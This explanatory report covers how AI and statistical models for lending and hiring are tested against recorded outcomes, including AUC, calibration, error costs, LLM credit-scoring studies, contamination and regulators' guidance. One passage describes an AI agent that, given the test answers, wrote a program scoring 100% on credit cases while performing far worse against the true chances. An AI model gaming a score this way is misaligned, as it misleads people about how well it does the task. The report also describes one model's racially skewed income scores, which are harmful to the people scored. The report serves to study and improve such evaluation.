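# Testing AI decisions in hiring, lending and other high-stakes settings against recorded outcomes

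## Scoring a decision against what happened

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and whom to release before trial. Some of these models are short formulas fitted to past records. Others are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can assess a whole application or case file in response to a written prompt. One way to test either kind is to compare its judgements with what people later did, such as whether the borrower repaid or the defendant returned to court.

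Researchers use four main designs to test a model's decisions. In a backtest, the model judges past cases whose outcomes are already recorded. In a test on constructed cases, researchers write the applications themselves so that they control which answer is right. A natural experiment uses chance differences in how institutions handle cases, such as when a court randomly assigns them to strict or lenient judges. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which cases the model is involved in, then track the outcomes.

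### One loan application

People arguing about whether "the AI was right" can switch between a prediction, a decision, a recorded outcome and an opinion without noticing. Suppose a model estimates a 12% chance that a woman applying for a bank loan will default (fail to repay). The bank then decides whether to approve the loan. If it does, its records will show some years later whether she repaid. A neighbour may think that someone who has held a steady job and looked after a sick parent deserves credit, whatever the estimate is.

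Only the recorded outcome is a fact on file. A tester can check the prediction against it, but not from one case, because a borrower with a 12% forecast of default may either repay or default. The tester has to collect many borrowers with forecasts near 12% and count the defaults. To check the decision, the tester also needs a value for each possible result and some idea of what would have happened under the opposite decision. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, a gap that researchers call selective labels. The tester can't use the bank's files to confirm or refute the neighbour's opinion. A survey can separately measure opinion alignment, which is how closely a model's opinions resemble people's.

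*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, similarly distinguishes between the prediction, the decision and the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant may be weighing punishment or deterrence as well as the risk that he will abscond, so a tester who infers the judge's forecast from the decision can be badly wrong. Likewise, a loan officer may reject an applicant she fully expects to repay, because the bank has stopped lending to that applicant's trade. The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Rearrest, for instance, is a proxy outcome, a recorded stand-in for crime, and many crimes never reach the police.

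### A thousand loans

Suppose a bank made 1,000 loans and 100 defaulted. The base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 10%. A model is later run on the original applications and flags 150 as loans to refuse. Of these, 60 had defaulted. Because the bank made all 1,000 loans, every outcome is known, and the results fill a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
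|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (refuse) | 60 true positives | 90 false positives | 150 |
| Not flagged (approve) | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means default, but some papers use the opposite convention. *Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016) counts the good borrower as the positive, so its false positives are bad loans classified as good. Anyone comparing error rates across papers needs to check first which convention each one uses.

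Most models return a score, and the bank flags and refuses applicants who score above a threshold. If the bank lowers its threshold from a 20% chance of default to 10%, it will normally catch more defaults but also turn away more people who would have repaid. The confusion matrix therefore describes the model at only one threshold.

The AUC avoids this problem by measuring ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a random defaulter above a random repayer, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the flag alone has an AUC of 0.75, because the defaulter is flagged and the repayer is not in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs, and the two tie in another 42%. Real AUCs are often near or below this. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools. On loan repayment, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*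 (2025) reports 0.73 for LightGBM, a conventional method based on decision trees, and 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three small LLMs it tested.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies of actual outcomes. In the example, 40% of the flagged loans and 4.7% of the others defaulted, so a calibrated model would give the two groups average scores of 40% and 4.7%. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave all 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a lender choose among them.

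The opposite failure also occurs, where a model ranks people well but gives inaccurate probabilities. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 LLMs ten facts about each of a large sample of US survey respondents and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. GPT-4o mini ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.85. But when it chose between lettered answers, the probabilities it assigned to them differed from the actual frequencies by 24 percentage points on average. When the prompt asked it to state a probability as a number, the gap fell to 5 points and the AUC fell only to 0.83. A tester who reported only the AUC would have missed the large error in the first set of probabilities.

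### What the errors cost

Accuracy is the share of cases that a rule gets right. The model gets 60 + 810 = 870 of the 1,000 loans right, or 87%. Approving everyone gets 900 right, or 90%, so a bank that judged only by accuracy would discard the model.

Now suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 500 and a default costs it 5,000. Approving everyone earns 900 × 500 = 450,000 and loses 100 × 5,000 = 500,000, for a net loss of 50,000. If the bank follows the model, it makes 850 loans. The 810 that are repaid earn 405,000 and the 40 that default cost 200,000, for a net gain of 205,000. The model is less accurate than approving everyone, but following it leaves the bank 255,000 better off.

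Rejecting the flagged applicants lost the bank 45,000 in earnings from 90 good borrowers but prevented 60 defaults that would have cost 300,000. The two sums would be equal if each default cost 750. The bank does better to use the model if a default costs more than that, and to approve everyone if it costs less. The same two confusion matrices can therefore support either ranking, and accuracy cannot decide between them, so a test of a decision rule has to state the cost of each kind of error.

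Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, in general, ranking rules by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. They point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used an LLM to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. Accuracy overstates a model's quality most when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

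*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy misleads because errors have unequal costs, not because the classes are unbalanced, as is commonly thought. Instead of the usual remedy of rebalancing the data, it proposes a weighted accuracy in which each case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. In the loan example, a defaulter counts ten times as much as a repayer. The model then scores (10 × 60 + 810) / (10 × 100 + 900), or 74%, and approving everyone scores 47%, which matches their ranking by money. This calculation assumes that every default costs the same, although real loans differ in size. In the paper's simulations with costs that varied from case to case, however, the measure stayed closely in line with total cost in almost every scenario.

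If the model is calibrated, the costs also determine the best threshold. Refusing an applicant is the better choice when the expected loss from lending exceeds the expected earnings. If p is the chance of default, this happens when p × 5,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 500, which means p is above 500/5,500, or about 9.1%. The base rate of 10% is just above this threshold, so lending to everyone loses money.

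A bank that sets its threshold at 9.1% is assuming that the predicted outcome happens in about 9.1% of the cases given that score. This kind of reliance on a model's probabilities is becoming more common. A new class of "decision models" returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers for software to act on, and OpenAI released a service of this general type, the Decisions API, in beta on October 6, 2026. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of three earlier decision models and found none that was calibrated across all the questions. When one kind of error was worse than the other, acting on the probabilities from one of the models, Jev, could give worse results than taking its most likely answer. The test cases were artificial, with correct answers that followed from written rules, so the finding can't be used to estimate a lender's losses, but it is a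 reason to check calibration before setting a threshold.

Court records don't show how bad each kind of mistake is, so a comparison has to assume it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compared judges' bail decisions with the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool, and the result depended on that assumption. The judges did better unless a bad outcome, such as a new crime, counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. A reader who weighs the two that way could accept all the study's results and still prefer the tool.

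### The people who decide now

A bank needs to know whether the model would do better than its own staff, so the test needs a human baseline, which is the performance of the people who now make the decision, on the same cases. Comparing the model with a policy of approving everyone is convenient but less useful, because few banks approve everyone.

Suppose the bank's loan officers, given the same 1,000 applications, would have refused 200 applicants, 70 of whom defaulted. Their accuracy would be 84%, lower than the model's. But the bank would earn 235,000 by following their decisions and 205,000 by following the model's, so replacing the officers with the model would be a mistake.

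The cases have to be the same because the base rate strongly affects the score. In a good year, when only 5% of borrowers default, a bank that approves all 1,000 applicants without assessing them earns 225,000, which is more than the model earned in the 10% year. If this year's model is compared with last year's officers, a difference in their scores could easily be due to the economy.

A comparison between people and AI systems also depends on the conditions they work under. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. It would draw its human sample from the general population of adults who have finished secondary school. That suits a study of general ability, but for lending the relevant comparison is with loan officers.

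In experiments on predicting reoffending, human accuracy can depend heavily on the set-up. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, lay participants in one experiment did rather well against the algorithm, but they were told after each answer whether it was correct. Later experiments without this feedback found considerably lower human accuracy. A judge in court also sees things that never enter the data, some informative and some noise. If the experimenter leaves these out, the participants and the algorithm work from the same information, but the participants are no longer doing a judge's job.

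People also need to know what they are being scored on. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about faults in human decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best choice. If a loan officer doesn't know that a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, her refusals reflect her guess about the costs as much as her skill.

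If a model will only advise, testers also need to score the decisions people make with its advice. The model could score better than the officers and still change nothing if they ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out methods for comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI's advice.

### Errors that no forecaster could avoid

Some of the model's 130 errors may be due to chance rather than bad forecasts. If each of the 150 flagged borrowers really had a 40% chance of default, and each of the other 850 a 4.7% chance, a forecaster who stated exactly those chances would have made no mistake. Yet if the bank then refused the 150 and approved the rest, on average 90 of the people it refused would have repaid, and 40 of those it approved would default.

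*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) splits prediction error, measured as the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, into two parts. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with identical records. Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes among those people. For a borrower in the 40% group, irreducible error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and no algorithm can reduce it using the same records.

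Researchers interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study to learn why the children's school grades at 15 were hard to predict. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict them from 12,942 survey answers gathered up to age 9, and the best model explained only about 19% of the variation. One boy, Charles, reported a grade average of 1.75, while the model predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. The model could not have used this information because the survey answers were collected years before the move.

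The part due to chance can rarely be measured, because each person lives only one life. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates a limit on it in one case. In a contest, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The organisers then simulated luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They scored forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that occurred with the share of actual births that were predicted, and which is 1 for a perfect forecast. With only these kinds of luck in the way, an ideal forecaster would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76. The simulated luck therefore explains part of the shortfall, and missing data, weak methods and kinds of luck that the simulation omitted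 could explain the sizeable remainder.

The lowest possible error rate can be calculated exactly for simulated borrowers, because the true chance of default is known for each written case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies of which 21.1% default, so always answering "no default" is wrong 21.1% of the time. For the same companies, the best possible classifier errs on 2.6% of cases when it has all eight relevant facts, 10.8% when the company's cash buffer is hidden, and 16.7% when its upcoming repayments are hidden as well. This supports the caution in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) that "irreducible" always means irreducible given a particular set of facts, so a lender who obtains better facts lowers the minimum error rate.

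One bad outcome therefore does not show that a decision was wrong. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a person who takes an umbrella after seeing the forecast has not made an error just because it stays dry. A test score can also be higher than good decisions would be expected to produce. Dai and colleagues gave an AI agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna access to the test answers and told it to maximise its accuracy. One program it wrote scored 100% on credit cases where the best attainable expected accuracy was 97.5%. The same program's accuracy was 96.1% when measured against the true chances of default, and without the test answers it matched only 83.8% of the outcomes.

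## Loan models tested on past loans

Loans are well suited to backtests because lenders keep both the application and the repayment record. US securities rules required LendingClub, a company that arranged loans online, to disclose its loan records, and researchers widely use them to test credit models. In most of the tests below, an LLM with no training on past loans ranked borrowers better than chance but worse than a conventional model trained on many thousands of loans. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison.

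### From a loan file to a score

The tester starts with a file that shows how each loan ended and decides what counts as a bad loan. Studies of LendingClub usually count loans that the lender charged off, meaning it gave up on collecting them. The public file of Home Credit, a consumer lender, marks borrowers who were more than a set number of days late on one of their first instalments. The loans should be old enough for their full term to have passed. Among three-year loans made last year, the only ones with a final outcome are those that defaulted quickly or were repaid early.

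The tester then removes everything recorded after the lending decision. Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) did this in *LendNova* by taking a snapshot of each Canadian customer's credit-bureau record just before a credit card application. They then checked whether, within 18 months, the account fell 90 days behind or the lender charged it off.

Some information was available at the time but still gives the model too much help. An interest rate, for example, largely reflects the lender's own estimate of the risk. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* left LendingClub's grade, sub-grade and interest rate in the inputs. The grade influenced all three LLMs more than any other input, and the sub-grade influenced LightGBM most, so the test partly measured how well the models could use LendingClub's own rating. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed these fields and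 the borrower's credit score. They also removed the monthly instalment, because anyone who knows the instalment, the loan amount and the term can work out the interest rate.

Next, each row of the file becomes a prompt. The simplest prompt lists the name and value of each field. Cruz and colleagues also began each prompt by saying where and when the survey took place, because the same facts can imply different chances in different populations. For JevRisk, ordinary code first adds up the applicant's credit history and checks it for warning signs, such as instalments paid at least five days late. The results go into a case file for Jev, one of the decision models introduced earlier. When the researchers instead gave Jev the raw Home Credit records, which ran to 553 entries for some applicants, its AUC fell from 0.628 to 0.604.

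About 31% of Home Credit applicants left their occupation blank, and Jev tended to rate a blank as riskier than a typical job. The researchers replaced Jev's rating for those applicants with a neutral value.

Finally, the tester obtains a probability for every loan, measures AUC and calibration, and compares the results with those of conventional models. Logistic regression, the industry standard, gives each fact a weight and turns the total into a probability. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are versions of it. For a fair comparison, the tester should train these models on earlier loans, give them the same facts as the LLM and score them on the same later loans.

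### Getting a probability from a language model

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can use these probabilities to estimate a borrower's chance of default. Suppose a prompt ends by asking whether the borrower will default, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens. The tester divides 0.06 by their sum, 0.30, and records a 20% chance of default. Cruz and colleagues did this with answers lettered A and B. They asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, because an answer's position can affect the probability an LLM gives it. The method works only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities, and some providers do not.

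The alternative is to ask the model to state a number, which works with any chat model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that a loan would be "Fully Paid", along with a brief explanation. A stated number can change when the tester repeats the question, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, a study of Chilean consumer loans, Beas Lagos and Díaz got consistent predictions at a temperature of zero. At higher temperatures the predictions varied, especially predictions of default.

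The two methods can give quite different probabilities, as they did for GPT-4o mini in the survey test described earlier. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on token probabilities and badly calibrated on stated ones, or the reverse. A published calibration figure therefore means little unless the study reports which method it used.

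### Results for language models

In the LendingClub test in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, LightGBM scored 0.73, ahead of Gemma-2-9B at 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B at 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B at 0.61. LightGBM had trained on about 317,000 loans, while the three LLMs, all from 2024, had no training on the task. Combining Gemma's predictions with LightGBM's gave 0.70, so the lender would have done better to use LightGBM alone.

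*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Zonghao Yang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 10,000 LendingClub loans made from 2014 to 2017 and shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. GPT-3.5 predicted that 1.7% of the loans would be charged off when the prompt told it to act as the borrower, and 36.1% when the prompt gave the same facts but told it to act as a credit expert. The actual rate was 12.3%. The paper appeared online in August 2026 but is dated June 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

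GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.505 in the borrower's role and 0.546 in the expert's, compared with 0.643 for XGBoost trained on loans from 2013. The best prompts raised GPT-3.5's AUC to 0.627, still slightly below XGBoost's, even though they included XGBoost's own prediction. Yang did find that GPT-3.5 added a little information about the return on each loan. When he combined the two models' forecasts, GPT-3.5's received a weight of about 5%, which was statistically significant.

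A few solved examples in the prompt may help an LLM, but they don't necessarily close the gap with conventional models. Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested this on a public file of credit card customers in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* The LLM had an AUC of 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Yet the LLM caught 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model, and had the highest F1. Those two measures depend on each model's threshold, so a lender that looked only at them could have picked the model that ranked customers less well.

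LLMs do better when researchers fine-tune them, that is, train them further on loans with known outcomes. Beas Lagos and Díaz report AUCs near 0.80 for their best fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, close to the best LightGBM model. Shamsi and colleagues fine-tuned FinBERT, a smaller language model trained on financial text, on Canadian credit records. Its AUC was 3.63% below that of the credit bureau's own score, which had an AUC of about 0.8. But fine-tuning requires the same labelled loans as LightGBM, so the lender loses the main convenience of an LLM, the ability to score applicants before any loans have been repaid.

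### How many past loans a conventional model needs

JevRisk is designed for lenders without such records. For each applicant, Jev answers one question about the risk in the person's occupation and another about their situation or recent borrowing. JevRisk multiplies the two resulting probabilities to get a score. Yang and colleagues ran it in 2026 on 4,000 Home Credit applicants and 4,000 LendingClub borrowers. Half of each group had repayment trouble. The even split makes the test more efficient and doesn't change the expected AUC.

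Without any labelled loans, JevRisk had an AUC of 0.628 on Home Credit and 0.651 on LendingClub. Counting each applicant's warning signs gave 0.587 and 0.574. The table shows the AUCs of three models trained on increasing numbers of past loans. The third, TabPFN, is a tabular foundation model, a type described below.

| Labelled loans | Home Credit: logistic regression | Home Credit: gradient boosting | Home Credit: TabPFN | LendingClub: logistic regression | LendingClub: gradient boosting | LendingClub: TabPFN |
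|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.587 | 0.564 | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.597 |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.630 | 0.664 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.656 |
| 10,000 | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| All available | 0.714 | 0.720 | not run | 0.681 | 0.678 | not run |

On Home Credit, logistic regression and TabPFN beat JevRisk by more than the test's margin of error once they were trained on 3,000 loans, about 240 of which had repayment problems. Gradient boosting needed 10,000 loans to do the same. On LendingClub, TabPFN needed 10,000 loans, while logistic regression and gradient boosting needed all 262,992.

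A new lender, or an old one entering a new market, could therefore find JevRisk useful for a while. It would still need some labelled loans to check that the system worked on its own customers, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The benefit would also be modest. If a lender refused the tenth of Home Credit applicants whom JevRisk rated riskiest, it would avoid about 20% of those who later had payment difficulties. Refusing a tenth at random would avoid 10%, and using gradient boosting trained on all the available loans would avoid 29%.

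The researchers also ran the same test with Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose LLM, unlike Jev, which is specialised. They used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its first token. Its AUCs were 0.617 and 0.605. Gemma-2-9B had a higher AUC on LendingClub in the earlier study, 0.67, but Gemma had been given LendingClub's grades and interest rates and Qwen3.5 had not, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

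Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to testing models on past loans. Yang's GPT-3.5 test cost $140 for 10,000 loans, while Jev could score all 307,511 Home Credit applicants for about $15.

### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models also come pretrained, but they take tables of numbers and categories as input instead of prompts. Developers train them on huge collections of tables, many of them artificial. A lender supplies a table of past loans with their outcomes, along with the new applications, and the model predicts the outcomes of the new applications without further training.

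*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loans and other credit. TabPFN-3 came first, with an average AUC of 0.764. The best conventional method, CatBoost, scored 0.750, even though the researchers tuned its settings for each dataset and left TabPFN-3 at its defaults. In a separate experiment, TabPFN-3's lead was larger when the models had less data to learn from. With 750 records per dataset, it scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677, whereas with 30,000 the scores were 0.763 and 0.754.

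The same was true when defaults were rare. The researchers removed defaulters from six large files until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted. TabPFN-3's AUC fell from 0.783 to 0.718, and CatBoost's fell from 0.770 to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression's. For a lender with a modest number of past loans, a tabular foundation model is therefore a stronger alternative to an LLM than conventional methods are.

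### Good rankings with bad probabilities

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than any other model in that benchmark, but its average prediction was below the actual default rate in all 14 files, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression ranked borrowers less well, but its average prediction was almost exactly right.

This is possible because a model could halve every borrower's probability of default without changing their order, and so without changing its AUC. But a lender that acts on those probabilities will lose money. The best threshold for the bank in the earlier example was 9.1%. A borrower with a true 16% chance of default now gets a score of 8%, so the bank approves the loan. On average, it earns 420 from the chance of repayment (84% of 500) and loses 800 from the chance of default (16% of 5,000). In effect, the bank's threshold has risen from 9.1% to 18.2%.

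Baesens and colleagues think underprediction matters less for approving loans than for managing a bank's overall risk. That is true if the bank refuses a fixed share of applicants, starting with the riskiest. But if it sets its threshold from costs, as in this example, underprediction leads directly to bad approvals.

JevRisk's scores have the same limitation by design. In one example, Jev gave a labourer a probability of 0.52 for difficulty repaying and 0.36 for a risky occupation, and the product was 0.187. This score ranks him above applicants with lower scores, but it doesn't mean he has an 18.7% chance of default. Yang and colleagues say the product is only for ranking, and they did not test its calibration.

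Training an LLM to follow instructions can distort its probabilities. Cruz and colleagues showed this in 2024 with survey questions about income and other topics. Before this training, models tended to give scores close to 50%, even for people whose income was fairly easy to guess. Afterwards, they often gave scores near 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B had an AUC of 0.86 both before and after, but it went from slightly underconfident to badly overconfident, with its average confidence 22 points above its accuracy. The distortion was more extreme in Gemma 7B, which had an AUC of 0.84 after instruction training but got only 37% of its answers right because it gave almost everyone a high chance of earning more than $50,000.

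Those results came from token probabilities. Asking the instruction-trained models to state a number usually helped. The best-calibrated model differed from task to task, so good calibration on incomes is weak evidence of good calibration on loans. An acceptable overall figure can also hide errors for particular groups. On average, Mixtral 8x22B scored Black respondents 17 points lower than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. A lender that applied a single threshold to such scores would in effect hold the two groups to different standards.

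Newer models can do much better, at least on some tasks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity tests, and their calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 points. But the models first received other agents' results on the same tests. A comparable loan test would give the model the default rates of similar borrowers before asking about a new one. A lender can't assume that a model calibrated under those conditions will stay calibrated when given only a single application.

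If a model ranks borrowers well by risk, the lender can often correct its predicted probabilities of default. If past borrowers who scored 8% defaulted 16% of the time, the lender can read a score of 8% as 16%, and adjust other scores the same way. Standard methods fit a smooth curve or a series of steps to the past results. This again requires loans with known outcomes, and the correction may stop working when the economy changes. Baesens and colleagues list as an open question how reliable the correction is for tabular foundation models over time and when there are few defaults.

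### Whether the model has already seen the loans

Anyone can download the LendingClub and Home Credit files, so an LLM's training data may include both the loans and their outcomes. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model could appear to predict a default when it is partly reproducing an outcome from its training data.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* argues that the risk of contamination is low because the models are unlikely to have seen the data in the format its prompts used. This argument is not very convincing, because a model that has read a table may recognise the same figures in a different layout. The paper did not test for contamination, and neither did Yang and colleagues.

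One check is to show the model part of a row and ask for the rest. If it can supply exact figures that it has no way of working out, it has probably memorised the file. A model that can't complete the row may still have memorised the loan's outcome. Its training data may also have included articles about which LendingClub borrowers defaulted, or about what happened to the economy after the loans were made. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* removed the dates and addresses, which makes that kind of knowledge harder to use.

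Private records are safer for testing because the model is less likely to have seen them in training. Shamsi and colleagues used data from a commercial credit bureau, and the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues includes two proprietary loan files. Loans made after the model's training data ends are the safest, but a three-year loan takes up to three years to produce an outcome, and by then the model will be out of date. Testers can shorten the wait by using early missed payments as the outcome, although these are only a proxy for default.

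### Training on the future

Splitting loans at random can also give conventional models an unfair advantage. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* randomly split loans from 2007 to 2016, using 80% to train LightGBM and 20% for testing. LightGBM could learn from loans made in the same month as a test loan, or years later, whereas a real lender has to predict next year's defaults before seeing any of them. The LLMs weren't trained on these loans, so the random split may have exaggerated LightGBM's lead.

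Splitting the loans by date makes the test more realistic. In the JevRisk study, the conventional models were trained on LendingClub loans made in 2013 and 2014, and all the models were tested on loans from 2015. The share of bad loans rose from 13.2% in 2013 and 2014 to 14.9% in 2015. A model that matched the earlier rate exactly would have been 1.7 points too low on average, and a random split would have hidden this error. The researchers could not split the Home Credit loans by date because that file has no application dates. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation instead of a date split, so each part of a file served in turn as the test set.

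Even a split by date can leak information. A three-year loan made in December 2014 may not finish until December 2017, so a lender deciding in January 2015 could not have known how it would end. The conventional models in the JevRisk study, however, learned the outcomes of such loans before they scored loans from 2015. To prevent this, the tester should train only on outcomes that were already known when the first test loan was made. In practice, a lender would have to wait longer than the table suggests before a conventional model overtook JevRisk.

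Contamination favours the LLM, while training on later loans favours the models it is compared with. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Fixing both would still leave the problem of selective labels, because the file includes only approved loans.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

On April 17, 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which lists "outcomes analyses" as part of checking a model. These compare a model's outputs with what actually happened, as a backtest does.

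The guidance is not binding, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management*, a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, notes that regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI, on the grounds that it is new and changing quickly. It therefore appears not to cover a bank that prompts an LLM to score applicants, though it does cover one that uses logistic regression. In April the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

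The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and that warning still applies to LLMs. For example, a bank would be misusing JevRisk's score if it treated it as a probability of default, because the score was built and tested only for ranking.

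## Hiring models tested on past applicants

An employer's records may show only what its staff thought of an applicant, whereas a bank's records show whether a borrower repaid. The tests of LLMs on job applicants described below score the models against employers' decisions, such as whom they interviewed. None of the tests measures how well the people hired did their jobs. Researchers have compared an older kind of language model's scores with job performance and found that the scores predicted it weakly.

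### What a hiring file records

The table lists six kinds of outcome that an employer may record, ordered by how much each depends on another person's judgement of the applicant.

| Recorded outcome | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Recruiter's rating | A recruiter's reading of the application |
| Interview pass | An interviewer's impression |
| Offer | The employer's preference among the finalists |
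| Retention | Whether both worker and employer choose to continue |
| Supervisor's rating | A manager's opinion after seeing the work |
| Measured output | The work itself, along with luck and working conditions |

The order is approximate. A supervisor's rating is also an opinion, but the supervisor, unlike the recruiter, has seen the person work. Retention doesn't depend on a rating, but good workers may leave for better jobs and poor ones may stay.

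A test on any of the first three outcomes mostly measures how well a model predicts the decisions of recruiters and hiring managers. Suppose a firm's recruiters reject anyone with a gap in their employment history, even though such people do the job equally well. A model that penalises gaps will score higher than one that ignores them because it copies the recruiters' mistake. In their review of AI recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) similarly treat better results on a company's private records as evidence about the task tested, not as proof of better hiring or job performance.

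Employers can't simply switch to the last three outcomes, because those exist only for the people they hired. A tester usually has to choose between an outcome that covers every applicant and one that reflects the work.

### Predicting interviews and offers

The hiring software company Eightfold tested its own product, Match Score, against nine LLMs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). Each model rated about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, with personal details removed from the résumés. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85. The best LLMs, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, scored 0.77, and the lowest, Llama 3.1, scored 0.74.

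The study counts a candidate as successful if, for example, the employer held an on-site interview, sent an offer or hired the person. The label therefore measures employers' decisions, not job performance. This gives Match Score an advantage, because Eightfold trained it on earlier hiring data, while the LLMs had only the résumé, the job description and a list of criteria. LightGBM had the same kind of advantage over untrained LLMs on LendingClub loans. If employers saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, the test is also circular, because the label partly reflects those ratings.

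Sood, in *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project, set a harder task. It used 1,594 candidates whom professional recruiters had already picked out for 18 jobs at startups, so few were obviously unsuitable. The outcome was whether the candidate reached an interview, and 31% did. On the 470 candidates kept for testing, methods that compared the words in the résumé and the job description had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. GPT-5.2 did better, and it improved as it learned more about the employer:

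| What GPT-5.2 had besides the résumé and job description | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.620 |
| Similar candidates whom the employer had accepted | 0.630 |
| The hiring manager's role, based on a transcript of what the manager wanted | 0.660 |
| Both | 0.685 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so the exact order is uncertain. But the pattern is what one would expect when the outcome is a manager's choice of whom to interview, because knowing what a manager likes is a good way to predict that choice, whether or not the manager judges applicants well.

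Both studies calculate a single AUC for candidates across many jobs, which can mislead. In RecruitBench, the share of candidates who reached an interview ranged from 12% for one job to 53% for another. Based on the published spread of rates, a program that scored every candidate with the interview rate for their job would have an AUC of about 0.64, if each job had a similar number of candidates. That is slightly higher than GPT-5.2 achieved with the plain prompt, but the program would be useless to a recruiter choosing among candidates for one job because they would all have the same score. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating the AUC within each job and averaging the results.

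The same effect appears in data from micro1, a recruitment platform with an LLM that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments there and analysed past records. Two of the researchers work at micro1. The records covered 4,372 candidates for 183 roles who had taken the AI interview and then met a hiring manager. The researchers trained two models on half of the records and used the other half to test how well each model predicted who would pass the manager's interview. One model used conventional information, such as a résumé score and the seniority of the role. The other also used the AI's skill ratings.

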